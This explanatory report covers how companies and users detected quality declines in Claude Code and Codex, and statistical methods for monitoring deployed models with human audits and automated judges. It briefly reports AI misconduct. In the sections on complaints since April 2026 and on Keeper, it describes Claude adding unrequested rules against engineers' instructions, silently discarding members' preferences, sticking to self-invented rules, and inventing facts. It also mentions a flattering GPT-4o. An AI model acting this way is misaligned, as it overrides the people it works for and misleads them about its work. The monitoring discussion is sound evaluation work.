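Customers can read their own conversations freely, and some did the kind of investigation that Anthropic's privacy rules make difficult. Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chip maker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. According to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), Laurenzo found that between late February and early March, Claude had stopped reading several files before making a change and begun editing much sooner. It also made more mistakes and needed more help.

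Cherny (bcherny on Hacker News) disputed part of this on 6 April. Laurenzo had estimated that Claude's reasoning was about 67% shorter by late February. Cherny pointed out that Claude Code had stopped displaying the reasoning that month, so the files on a user's computer might not contain it. This is a good reason to doubt the 67% figure, but it doesn't explain why Claude read fewer files before editing. Some of that shift seems to have come before Anthropic lowered the default on 4 March. One possible cause is adaptive thinking, which Anthropic introduced on 9 February and which lets the model decide how long to reason.

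Anthropic's engineers can read conversations that users send them. One user gave Cherny the reference numbers of some reports, and Cherny described the five transcripts in another post. All of the sessions had used high effort, so the lower default effort setting wasn't the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number for a payment service, while the turns with a lot of reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning and suggested switching it off for now.

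The postmortem doesn't list skipped reasoning among its causes. Five transcripts from one dissatisfied user can suggest this explanation but can't confirm it, because Claude may also have skipped reasoning on many turns that it got right. Users who tried Cherny's suggestion of turning off adaptive thinking reported conflicting results. One said it made a huge difference, while another got similarly poor answers. Anthropic could have settled the question by running the same tasks many times with the setting on and off.

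Companies can also study conversations in bulk without anyone reading them. In Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside research groups designed studies for a tool that returns only aggregate results. The pilot was about how people use Claude, but a similar tool could count how often users correct Claude before and after each release. It would be less useful for finding out why Claude made the errors, since engineers usually need a full example to reproduce a bug.

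### Users' criticism and Anthropic's reply

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's response than about the faults. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and that some users felt "gaslit". On 6 April, the day before Anthropic reversed the medium effort setting, Cherny was still defending it as the best balance for most users.

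Some people suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had made Claude worse to save it. Anthropic replied that the faults had specific technical causes, which it had documented in full, though it acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Lowering Claude's effort and deleting old reasoning from idle sessions would both have reduced Anthropic's computing costs, whatever the reasons for doing so.

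Anthropic also states that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is hard to reconcile with the effort change unless "models" is read narrowly. The model stayed the same, but Anthropic chose a default effort level that it knew would give slightly worse results in exchange for speed. Users who judge Claude Code by its work have little reason to care about that distinction.

LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticizes the seven weeks between the first change and the explanation. Rajesh Jethwa, the technology chief of a software consultancy, told LeadDev that during an incident, developers most need to hear that somebody is investigating, even before the cause is known. Anthropic could have told them this, because it had been looking into the reports since early March. It has since opened an account on X to explain product decisions to developers.

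Status pages work well for faults that a server can count. On 27 November 2026, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) announced a rise in failed requests at 10:34 UTC and a fix at 10:40. Software can detect a failed request within seconds because it produces an error message. A wrong answer produces no such message, so the server handles it like any other successful request.

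InfoQ also quotes a user who claimed that instructions to be brief remained in the system prompt after 20 April. The user cited phrases such as "short and concise", which are different from the numerical limits that Anthropic had withdrawn, so both accounts may be right. The user's script for counteracting these instructions reportedly improved Claude's work, but this is weak evidence without a controlled comparison. Another commenter asked Anthropic to at least announce every change to the system prompt, because customers may have chosen the product based on benchmarks run with an earlier version.

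### Complaints since April 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on some AI research work, so at first a developer who got a poor answer could not have known whether it was a bug to report or a deliberate restriction. Fortune (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, calling the secrecy "appalling". Anthropic soon changed course, and said in a later Fortune (2026) report that the restrictions didn't affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work.

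In November some users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese news item that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, reports Anthropic's denial. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team said the company had limited Fable 5.2's ability to do AI research but had not trained it to secretly undermine work. He attributed some of the behavior to excessive caution, in which Claude sticks to rules it made up during a long task. Long sessions had also been the weakest area of Anthropic's tests in the spring.

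Several accusers treated Claude's own admissions as proof. Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, objected that asking a model proves nothing, because after a long and frustrating session it will nearly always apologize, even if it made the right choice. The same caution applies when engineers ask a coding agent why it failed.

The matchmaking service Keeper had better evidence. Jake Kozloski, who runs it, says that an audit with Google's Gemini 4 Neon found rules in the company's code that Claude had added against the instructions of Keeper's engineers. Faisal (2026) reports in *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* that Kozloski shared a test in which a member marked light skin and blue eyes as very important. The system discarded the whole entry, including the eye color. Keeper estimates that this happened to about 6.5% of the members who had written down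 preferences about looks.

These are Kozloski's own figures, and they don't show why Claude wrote the rules. Dropping the eye color without telling anyone is a wrong output by most standards, whether or not Claude should have helped to match people by skin color. Anthropic would have had trouble finding this problem with a benchmark or a server log, because the code ran without errors and the missing preferences were in Keeper's own database.

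## OpenAI's search for a decline in Codex

In autumn 2025 OpenAI received complaints about Codex, its coding agent, similar to those Anthropic had received about Claude. Anthropic eventually identified the faults that had made Claude worse, but OpenAI found no single fault large enough to explain the complaints about Codex. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex, and his team described their investigation in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), published on 31 October.

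Complaints had been growing since around 15 September, when OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-5-Codex. In *Severe regression in GPT-5 Codex performance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer described a demonstration for management that went wrong after an update, when steps that had taken 2 minutes began to take 20. OpenAI's staff hadn't noticed Codex getting worse when they used it themselves, and the company's main product metrics didn't show a decline either. The team decided to investigate because it didn't understand the reports.

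### From a complaint to the hardware behind it

The team started by improving /feedback, a command that users type inside Codex. The user labels the result as a bug, good, bad or other, and can add a comment. Engineers can trace the conversation to the exact hardware that ran the model. Anthropic's engineers had no such link that August. With the improved command and some internal tools, OpenAI's engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

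OpenAI also encouraged more people to use /feedback, because it wanted enough reports to spot a problem on any group of servers or type of hardware. If 100 reports a day were spread evenly across 20 groups of servers, each group would average five. By chance alone, at least one group would produce ten or more on nearly half of all days. With 1,000 reports a day, each group would produce about 50, and a jump to 100 would almost certainly mean that something was wrong.

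### Making the system simpler

OpenAI moved all its employees to the setup that customers used, about six months before Anthropic promised something similar. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches for turning a change on or off without releasing new software, and began removing 80 more. Ten flags allow 1,024 combinations, and a fault may appear in only a few of them.

A small group of engineers then spent Monday to Friday proposing causes and testing them one at a time, either rejecting each idea or fixing what they found. This was a sensible way to help customers quickly, but it made the cause of any improvement harder to identify. If complaints had fallen the following week, the reason could have been a removed flag, a repaired bug or the publicity about the investigation.

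### Looking for faults in who stays

Most dissatisfied users never type /feedback, so the team also looked at retention, or whether people keep using the product. It trained models to relate hourly retention to features of each request, including the AI model, the Codex version, the operating system, the time of day, the server cluster, the hardware and the customer's plan. If people whose requests went to one type of hardware left more often than otherwise similar users, engineers had a reason to test that hardware.

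Retention is a noisy signal because people also leave when Codex has finished their work, but it covers every user and needs no reviewer. If 70% of users normally continue into the next hour and 68% do on faulty hardware, about 8,400 users in each group are enough to detect the difference reliably.

OpenAI had less success with this kind of signal in the GPT-4o episode, where the flattering version brought people back more often. Retention is better suited to comparing hardware, because everyone in the comparison can be using the same model. The groups may still differ, though. For instance, if the older machines mostly handled overflow at busy hours, impatient users could make them look worse than they were. The team therefore also ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found slight problems on some older machines. The retention models gave this finding some support, and OpenAI took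 the machines out of service.

### What the team found and ruled out

The old hardware was one of several small problems.

| Problem | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Some older hardware performed slightly worse | Evaluations, with some support from retention | Removed the hardware |
| Codex repeatedly summarized long conversations | Evaluations got worse with each summary | Avoided summaries of summaries and warned users |
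| Codex deleted and re-created files after a failed edit | Some user reports | Planned limits on risky sequences of edits |
| Codex retried slow tasks with ever longer waiting times | A few sessions sent as feedback | Began work on models that handle slow tasks better |
| Codex switched languages in mid-sentence | User reports, traced to a sampling bug | Prepared a fix |

The summaries come from a feature called compaction. When a conversation nearly reaches the model's length limit, Codex has the model summarize it, clears the conversation and continues from the summary. Each summary can lose details, and a summary of a summary can lose more. A growing share of sessions used compaction, so more users ran into this problem even if the feature worked as well as before.

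The sampling bug was in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose, so that its output fits a required format. The bug could push the model into sequences unlike those it had learned from. In one example, Codex began explaining code in English and finished in Korean. OpenAI estimates that the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, too few to show in an overall failure rate.

The team also rejected several explanations. It ran evaluations on every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards and found no decline. Version 0.45 did equally well with about 10% fewer tokens. Neither web search nor two months of changes to the prompt had made Codex worse. Engineers reviewed more than 100 code changes to the API that carries requests to the model, and compared the tokens that different versions sent. They found two extra line breaks around the description of the model's tools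 and concluded that these made no difference.

Average response times had improved, although some users complained that Codex had become slower. Both can be true if a few tasks take much longer while most get a little faster.

### How much a null result rules out

OpenAI said it found no conclusive large issue that would explain a steady decline, which is a narrower claim than saying Codex hadn't got worse. Tibo's report doesn't give the number of test items or the margins of error, so readers can't tell how small a decline the evaluations would have caught. As with MarginLab's tracker, a real fall of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

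Reading the reports has a similar limit. If the engineers had read 500 randomly chosen reports and found none caused by a particular fault, that fault would probably account for less than 0.6% of all reports, by the rule for zero errors in the section on Meta. But this holds only if the engineers would recognize the fault from a report. A report that Codex "feels slow" might be caused by busy servers, a model that keeps working on a task for longer, or a problem on the user's own computer.

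OpenAI attributed the complaints to the small problems together with changes in how people used Codex. This is plausible, but the company didn't show that these causes account for the increase in complaints. Several fixes hadn't reached users when it published its findings, so it couldn't yet report whether they helped.

### When users change and the model doesn't

More people were using Codex, and using it more often. Their setups had also become more complex, with more outside tools connected, and OpenAI's evaluations favored simpler setups. All of this can lead to more complaints even if the model hasn't changed.

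Suppose a coding agent completes 90% of simple tasks and 60% of difficult ones. Early users give it mostly simple tasks at first, then more difficult ones.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | 700 | 500 |
| Difficult tasks | 300 | 500 |
| Failed tasks | 190 | 250 |

The failure rate rises from 19% to 25%, although the coding agent is as good as before. If the number of tasks also doubles, failures rise from 190 to 500. Users may also come to expect more, so the same quality that amazed them in the first month may annoy them in the second.

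An operator can test this explanation by storing a random sample of the first month's tasks and running them again the next month. If the pass rate is the same, the coding agent probably hasn't got worse at that kind of work. OpenAI's comparison of Codex versions was a similar test, but it used evaluation tasks, which may not have resembled customers' work.

Compaction, Codex's automatic summarizing of a conversation, shows why it can be misleading to divide the blame between users and product. More sessions used compaction, but OpenAI reports that turns and tokens per session stayed fairly steady, so longer conversations don't obviously explain the increase. OpenAI also says that new features such as compaction encouraged some of the shifts in behavior. When Codex summarizes a developer's conversation, the developer gets a less accurate coding agent, even if the model and the quality of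 each summary stay the same.

### The fault that OpenAI missed

In January 2026 John Zachary Fitch, an outside developer, found a fault that had been in Codex throughout the October investigation. His *Ghost in the Codex Machine* traces it to a security change that OpenAI merged on 30 September 2025 and shipped the next day in version 0.43.0.

Codex often starts other programs on the user's computer, for example to run a calculation or test code. These programs need libraries, which are shared collections of code, and some computers store the libraries' location in a setting called LD_LIBRARY_PATH (DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH on a Mac). The security change deleted these settings when Codex started, because attackers can use them to make a program load malicious code. Programs that Codex launched could no longer find their fast mathematical libraries. Some used slower libraries, and some ran on the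 computer's main processor instead of the graphics chip. Usually no error message appeared.

In its release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI confirmed the fault, said it caused slowdowns of "10x+", notably in programs that use graphics chips, and thanked Fitch for the investigation. The engineers' description of the repair, *fix: remove existing process hardening from Codex CLI*, adds that OpenAI had introduced the security measure as a precaution, not in response to a known weakness. It also cites another issue about the same settings, numbered lower than Fitch's, so he was probably not the first to report the problem.

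Fitch opened his issue on 8 January, and OpenAI merged the fix the next day, 100 days after the faulty version shipped. In his main test, a mathematical calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, so the fault made it take 11.3 times as long. He also reports that work on graphics chips took 100 to 300 times as long, but he doesn't give the timings for that figure.

These factors apply to individual programs, not to everything Codex does. Suppose a task normally takes ten minutes, including 30 seconds of such calculations. If the calculations took 11.3 times as long, they would take about five and a half minutes and the whole task about 15. A developer whose work didn't depend on these settings would notice nothing. Neither Fitch nor OpenAI says what share of users had the problem.

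A slow calculation can lead to a wrong output if Codex stops waiting for a test and guesses the result. A shorter version of Fitch's account lists timeouts among the effects. In its October investigation, OpenAI had noticed Codex retrying tasks with longer and longer waiting times and attributed this to the model being very persistent. The deleted settings may have caused some of those cases, though nobody has checked.

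### Why the investigation didn't find it

The evaluations of Codex versions began with 0.40, so they covered releases from before and after the fault. But they presumably ran on computers where programs could find their libraries without the deleted settings, in which case every version would have scored the same. Giving employees the customers' version of Codex wouldn't necessarily have revealed the fault either, because it also depended on how each computer was set up. The new feedback records identified OpenAI's hardware, but the fault occurred on customers' computers.

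The settings also disappeared before Codex started logging, and only in release builds, so engineers who tested a development build would have seen nothing wrong. In December 2025 an OpenAI engineer fixed a different bug in the same startup code, which could crash Codex on computers with unusual characters in their settings. The note on that fix, *fix: pre-main hardening logic must tolerate non-UTF-8 env vars*, says that this crash also occurred in a release build but not in a development build.

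The most direct test is to run a one-line program outside Codex and again inside it, then compare the settings it prints. Fitch used this method and recommends making it a permanent automated test. Like a check for Claude's deleted reasoning, it gives a clear answer without statistics, but somebody has to think of the test first.

Fitch writes that OpenAI's team "investigated for weeks and walked away without a root cause". This is too harsh, since the dedicated group worked for one week and found several real problems. His page also presents the episode to recruiters as proof of his skills. The fault shipped in October, so it can't explain the September complaints, including the demonstration that slowed down tenfold. But it shows that OpenAI's list of causes was incomplete.

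### The decline of May 2026

OpenAI reacted much faster the next time. On 15 May 2026 at 16:11 UTC, it began investigating reports that GPT-5.5, then the newest model in Codex, was performing worse for some users. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of the status updates, shows that OpenAI applied a fix at 00:35 the next morning, about eight hours later. It declared the problem over after about 32 hours.

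Sottiaux wrote on X that the team had fixed two issues that "could explain" a decline over roughly the previous 48 hours (Editor J, *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, 2026). In 2025, OpenAI announced its investigation more than five weeks after launching GPT-5-Codex. It had promised in October to set up a permanent team to monitor how Codex performs in real use, which may partly explain the faster response. But a sudden fault is also easier to notice than a gradual one, and two incidents are too few to tell these explanations apart.

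Sottiaux also promised to reset customers' usage limits that evening. *Why Did Codex Usage Limits Suddenly Reset?* (2026) treats the reset as compensation and notes that OpenAI had recorded errors and slow responses in Codex on 13 May, about when the decline began. The two events may be connected, but according to Editor J, OpenAI never explained what the two issues were. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an evaluation could have caught them.

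The public evidence still suggests that users noticed the problem first. In the forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, several people described ignored instructions and long waits. A forum reply announced a recent fix, and later replies asked users to reproduce any remaining problem, send it with /feedback and give support the session's reference number. These reports would have let engineers trace complaints as they had in 2025. Some users still saw no improvement, and one wasn't sure whether anything had changed.

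The same user later gave the work to Claude Opus 4.8, which solved in one attempt what GPT-5.5 had struggled with for days. This is weak evidence of a decline, because Opus may have been better at the task. A participant in another thread, *Need to have serious discussion with the $200/month plan*, blamed conversations overloaded with irrelevant material and suggested giving GPT-5.5 the same problem with the same fresh start Opus had. That would compare the two models more fairly, but only repeating tasks from before May could show whether GPT-5.5 itself had changed.

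Stet's *GPT-5.5 High Regression Check on GraphQL-go-tools* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's results from 5 May and 18 May on the same 21 tasks from one software project. GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 19 tasks the first time and 18 the second. The number of solutions that matched the intent of the human developers' work fell from 14 to 12.

Four matching solutions became non-matching in the second run, and two non-matching solutions became matching. Stet calls this a real regression in direction, but the evidence for one is weak. If nothing had changed, six such switches would split at least this unevenly about 69% of the time. The second run also took place after OpenAI had declared the problem over, so it couldn't measure how bad the decline had been.

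### Answers that stopped at 516 tokens

In late June, an outsider again reported a possible fault. A user called vguptaa45 examined 390,195 responses in local Codex records and found 3,363 that used exactly 516 reasoning tokens. *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) reports a rate of 44% for GPT-5.5 and 1.3% for other models. Since 3,363 is less than 1% of the responses, the 44% must apply to only a small part of them.

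A count like this can show a pattern that an average doesn't. If 40% of responses stop at 516 tokens and the rest use 7,000, the average is about 4,400, which looks unremarkable, but a graph of all the lengths would show a spike at 516.

The spike alone doesn't prove that the answers were wrong, because easy questions need little reasoning. Another user therefore gave GPT-5.5 the same hard problem ten times. The four attempts that stopped at 516 tokens were all wrong, and the six that used 6,000 to 8,000 tokens were all correct. If reasoning length and correctness were unrelated, the four wrong answers would match the four short attempts only once in 210 times. This is good evidence that short reasoning and wrong answers were linked on that problem, but it doesn't show how many ordinary coding tasks were affected.

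Some users suspected that the system was misclassifying hard questions as easy and cutting the reasoning short. They reported that adding "THIS IS HARD" to the prompt restored longer reasoning. By 9 July OpenAI had not given an official explanation, and vguptaa45 did not claim to have proved that the system was cutting the reasoning off. In this user's records, the share of responses at 516 tokens peaked at 53% in May, the month of the reported decline, but nobody has shown that the two are connected.

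## Combining a few human checks with many automated ones

OpenAI's engineers sorted through more than 100 reports about Codex a day, but no company can have people check every answer its AI system gives. An automated judge can, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines human and automated checks. The judge grades every answer, reviewers grade a small random sample, and the operator uses the sample to correct the judge's error count. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turned this method into an alarm for AI systems in use.

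### Correcting the judge's count

Count each verdict as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The corrected error rate is then

judge's average over all answers + average of (reviewer's verdict − judge's verdict) over the audited answers

In the earlier audit of the hypothetical assistant, reviewers checked 400 of its 100,000 weekly answers and found 16 wrong (4%, plus or minus 1.9 percentage points). The operator can add one of two automated judges.

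| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers flagged | 6% | 4.5% |
| Audited answers flagged | 24 | 18 |
| Flagged and really wrong | 12 | 15 |
| Flagged but right | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong but not flagged | 4 | 1 |
| Disagreements with reviewers | 16 | 4 |
| Corrected error rate | 4% | 4% |
| Margin of error | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |

Judge A flagged eight more of the 400 audited answers than the reviewers did, a difference of 2 percentage points. Subtracting this from its overall rate of 6% gives 4%. Judge B's correction is half a point, and its corrected rate is also 4%.

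The judge's average over 100,000 answers has almost no sampling error, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the correction. If the judge and the reviewers often disagree, the correction could easily differ in another random sample. Judge A disagreed with the reviewers 16 times, as often as the assistant was wrong, so adding it to the reviewers' checks does not narrow the margin of error. Judge B disagreed only four times, so adding it halves the margin. Reviewers alone would have to check about 1,540 answers to match that precision.

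Combining the two kinds of check helps when the audit sample is unrepresentative. Suppose the true error rate is still 4%, but 24 of the 400 audited answers happen to be wrong. The audit alone would give an estimate of 6%. Judge B flags 26 of the audited answers (6.5%) but still only 4.5% of all answers, so the sample was evidently worse than the rest of the traffic. The judge's rate on the audited answers is half a point too high, so the corrected estimate is 4.5% minus half a point, or 4%.

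In this simple form, the method helps only if the judge disagrees with reviewers less often than the system gives a wrong answer. Judge A agrees with reviewers on 96% of answers, but so would a judge that never flagged anything, because 96% of the answers are right. The requirement is much harder to meet when errors are rare. In the earlier example of ten dangerous medicine answers a week, the judge would have to disagree with reviewers on fewer than one answer in 10,000.

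An operator can get something out of a weaker judge by giving it less weight:

audited error rate + weight × (judge's rate over all answers − judge's rate on the audited ones)

A weight of 1 gives the simple form, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. With a weight of about one half, Judge A would reduce the margin to 1.5 points. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the reviewers', and is close to zero for a useless judge.

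Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tried the weighted form on 568 conversations from a public safety benchmark. Experts had marked 52.5% of the conversations as risky, while the automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked about 65.5%. The researchers hid all but 100 of the expert labels and repeated the estimate 1,000 times with different labels visible. The corrected ranges contained the true rate about as often as they should. Ranges based on the judge alone were narrower but centered on the wrong number. Combining 100 expert labels with the judge's labels gave about the same precision as 143 to 157 expert labels alone, which is a useful but modest gain.

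Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) argue in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can at most double the value of the human labels. According to *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026), this limit applies when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. It therefore applies to Judge A, since Judge A and the assistant are both right 96% of the time. Judge B is more accurate than the assistant and saves almost three-quarters of the labels. A company that already uses the best available model in its product may struggle to find a judge more accurate than that model, unless it can make the judge's task easier, for example by showing it the customer's booking and the current policy.

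### An alarm that allows constant checking

Zhang and colleagues divide time into steps, which could be hours or days. At each step, reviewers label a few answers and the judge labels many more. Software calculates the corrected error rate for that step and averages it with all the earlier ones. It then subtracts a margin to get a lower bound, and the true average is very unlikely to be below this bound. Before launch, the operator calculates an upper bound on the normal error rate and chooses how much of an increase to tolerate. The alarm goes off when the lower bound rises above the sum of these two numbers. For example, if the upper bound is 4% and the tolerance is 1 percentage point, the alarm limit is 5%.

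An ordinary 95% margin wouldn't work here, because each new look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm, as with MarginLab's daily tests. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a standard test repeated after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for a test built for constant checking.

Li's test works like a series of bets. An operator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that the assistant's error rate is at most 5%. Each wrong answer in the audit multiplies the money by 1.95, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.95. If the error rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 1 (0.05 × 1.95 + 0.95 × 0.95), so the operator can't expect to gain. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the money then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the operator raises the alarm at $20, the risk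 of a false alarm stays at or below 5% no matter how often or how long the operator checks the results.

This protection makes small changes slow to detect. If the true error rate were 10%, the money would reach $20 after roughly 145 audited answers. At 6%, reaching $20 would take about 3,000 audited answers even with the best multipliers, or more than seven weeks at 400 a week.

The bound Zhang and colleagues use gives the same kind of guarantee, because its margin is wide enough to cover all the steps at once. The margin also depends on how much the estimates vary from step to step. A good judge reduces this variation, so the bound can cross the limit sooner.

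### What the guarantee assumes

The reviewed and unreviewed answers at each step must be independent random draws from the same traffic, and each step must include at least one reviewed answer. The operator has to set the judge's weight using only earlier steps. The measure of error must have fixed limits, such as 0 for right and 1 for wrong. Zhang and colleagues assume nothing about the judge's accuracy or how the traffic changes over time.

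Independence is easy to violate, for example when many answers come from one long conversation. Merad and colleagues deal with this by averaging within each group of related answers before calculating the margin.

The method also treats the reviewers' verdicts as correct, so it can't remove a misunderstanding they all share. Reviewers should give their verdicts before they see the judge's, because the tutors in the earlier study usually went wrong when the AI's label was wrong. If reviewers copied the judge, their disagreements with it would disappear, the correction would shrink toward zero, and the small margin of error would make a bad estimate look precise.

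### How quickly the alarm went off

Zhang and colleagues tested the alarm on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, with questions from benchmarks on subjects such as medicine and common sense. At each step, the alarm received one answer checked against the correct label and 15 answers labeled only by the judge. From step 200, the researchers added harder questions, chosen because a related model had failed them. The model's true average error rate rose above the limit at step 280.

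In the main comparison, the alarm went off at around step 500 with the judge and around step 530 with the correct labels alone, so the judge cut the delay from 250 steps to 220, or by 12%. Stronger judges did better.

| Judge | Average step of the alarm | Delay after the limit was passed |
|---|---|---|
| None (correct labels only) | about 530 | 250 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 509 | 229 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 498 | 218 |
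| GPT-4.1-nano | 477 | 197 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 472 | 192 |
| GPT-4.1 | 450 | 170 |

GPT-4.1 cut the delay by about a third but required 15 automated verdicts for every correct label. The model still gave more than 2,700 answers after passing the limit and before the alarm went off.

In runs without the harder questions, the false-alarm rate stayed below its target of 15% at every step. For most experiments, Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. An operator who accepted only 5% would have to wait longer for a true alarm. The labels came from benchmarks with known answers, so the experiments didn't include reviewers who make mistakes or take a week to reply.

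A similar test with images shows that correct labels are necessary. As the images became noisier, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The alarm went off at around step 760 with a judge and labels, and at around step 800 with labels alone. A method from earlier research that used no labels after launch never raised an alarm during the test.

A poor judge can also make the alarm slower than it would be with labels alone. The corrected estimate for a single step can be negative or greater than 1, so the method needs a wider margin. A judge helps only if it reduces the variation in the estimates enough to make up for the wider margin. Zhang and colleagues found that the alarm could be slower when they gave an inaccurate judge full weight, but adjusting the weight as results came in made it about as fast as with labels alone.

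Averaging over the whole history causes another delay. If the invented assistant's error rate is 4% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 6%, the average since launch takes another 50 weeks to reach 5%. Merad and colleagues note this delay in their own version of the alarm and suggest averaging over a recent window. Zhang and colleagues designed their alarm for lasting declines, so an operator who also worries about declines that last only an afternoon needs a second, faster check.

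### Using complaints to choose what to audit

Adding user complaints to a random audit inflates the measured error rate, because answers that users complain about are more likely to be wrong. If reviewers checked all 680 of the invented assistant's weekly thumbs-downs and added them to the random 400, they would find 216 errors in 1,080 answers, an error rate of 20%, which is five times the true rate.

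The judge doesn't remove this bias. If Judge B made mistakes on the thumbs-downs at the same rates as in the random sample, it would miss about 13 of the 200 wrong answers and flag about 4 of the 480 right ones. If the operator then calculated the correction from all 1,080 answers, the estimate would be about 5.1%. Missed errors would have too much influence on the correction because wrong answers are more common among the thumbs-downs.

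Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, show that a bigger sample doesn't help either. They used PRISM, a set of conversations in which users had rated every response, so the true averages were known. They drew samples in which responses users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others. The bias remained as the samples grew, and the calculated ranges contained the true averages far less often than they should have.

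The operator can still use complaints to choose which answers to audit, as long as it records each answer's chance of selection. Suppose reviewers check 100 random thumbs-downs out of 680 and 300 random answers from the other 99,320. As in the stratified audit of refund answers, each checked thumbs-down gets a weight of 6.8, and each of the other checked answers gets a weight of about 331. If the operator also uses an automated judge, it applies the same weights to the differences between the human and automated verdicts.

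This audit would find about 41 errors, compared with 16 in a purely random one, and the extra errors would be useful for the regression set. But the margin of error on the overall error rate would grow from 1.9 to about 2.2 percentage points. Only 5% of the assistant's errors receive a thumbs-down, so checking more complaints leaves reviewers less time for the answers that contain the other 95%.

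A signal that covers more of the errors can improve both. Pinterest selects posts for its daily audits using risk scores from its safety software (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). A post's chance of selection rises with its score and its number of views. The formula adds a small constant to every score, so even a post scored as harmless can be selected. If the scores become less accurate, the margins of error widen but the prevalence estimate stays unbiased. Dobi and colleagues also report that measured prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is a good reason not to replace the audit with reports.

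### How reliable the judge is

An automated judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four language models check whether 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions. Each model repeated its checks up to 90 times. More than 99% of the verdicts matched across repeats, but the reasons often changed. When the judges checked a word limit, the most common reason appeared in as few as 19% of the repeats, because the models' word counts kept changing.

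The 19% somewhat overstates the problem, because Shergadwala counted 155 and 156 words as different reasons even though both are well within a limit of 200. The study also used temperature zero, which reduces random variation, and it didn't measure how many of the steady verdicts were correct. Still, the study gives an operator reason not to treat a judge's explanation as evidence. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything code can check, such as word counts and file formats, and keeping language models for questions of meaning and tone.

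Judges can also change over time. Some operators measure a judge's mistakes once and reuse the result. Judge A caught 12 of the 16 wrong answers (75%) and falsely flagged 12 of the 384 right ones (3.1%). From these rates alone, the operator can correct later counts without new audits:

(share flagged − false-flag rate) / (share of errors caught − false-flag rate)

With 6% flagged, this gives 4%, as before. Suppose a new version of the assistant writes more clearly but makes just as many errors, and the judge flags only 1% of its correct answers. The judge would then flag about 4% of all answers, and correcting this with the old rates would give an error rate of 1.2%. The operator would wrongly believe most of the errors had gone. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that even moderate differences of this kind can materially distort estimates, and that comparisons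 between models are affected most. Zhang and colleagues' method avoids the problem by measuring the correction again at every step, as long as the same version of the judge grades all the answers in that step.

An operator who treats the judge's score as the truth can't tell whether a drop in the score comes from the system or the judge. Li's remedy is an anchor set, a group of human-graded answers that the current judge repeatedly regrades. The answers and human grades never change, so a shift in the judge's scores on this set must come from the judge.

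In Li's simulations, the judge changed without warning from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and one regrading for every five new answers, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on assistants' answers and in 50 of 60 runs on summaries. With 50 anchors and a quarter as many regradings, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each.

A stricter judge causes more trouble because it can make a healthy system appear to decline. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the best settings correctly flagged the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistants' answers and in all 120 on summaries. In half of these runs, the system had also got worse. Li's rule flags the judge rather than the system whenever both alarms go off close together, so the operator still has to repair the judge and test the system again.

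Anchors can't show whether the judge still agrees with people on new kinds of cases. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for an unchanged judge that agrees with people less because the cases have changed. If customers start asking about a new product that the judge has no information about, its scores on last year's anchors won't change, so the operator needs fresh human labels to notice the problem. *PromptOps* also warns that new instructions for the judge can fix known mistakes and cause others, so the old cases remain useful as a regression set.

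### Monitoring by capability in health care

Hospitals may use one language model for dozens of tasks, and few have enough clinicians to audit each one. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring capabilities, such as summarizing or translating, across all the tasks that use them. Automated judges would screen outputs often and cheaply, and people would review the flagged cases less often but in more depth.

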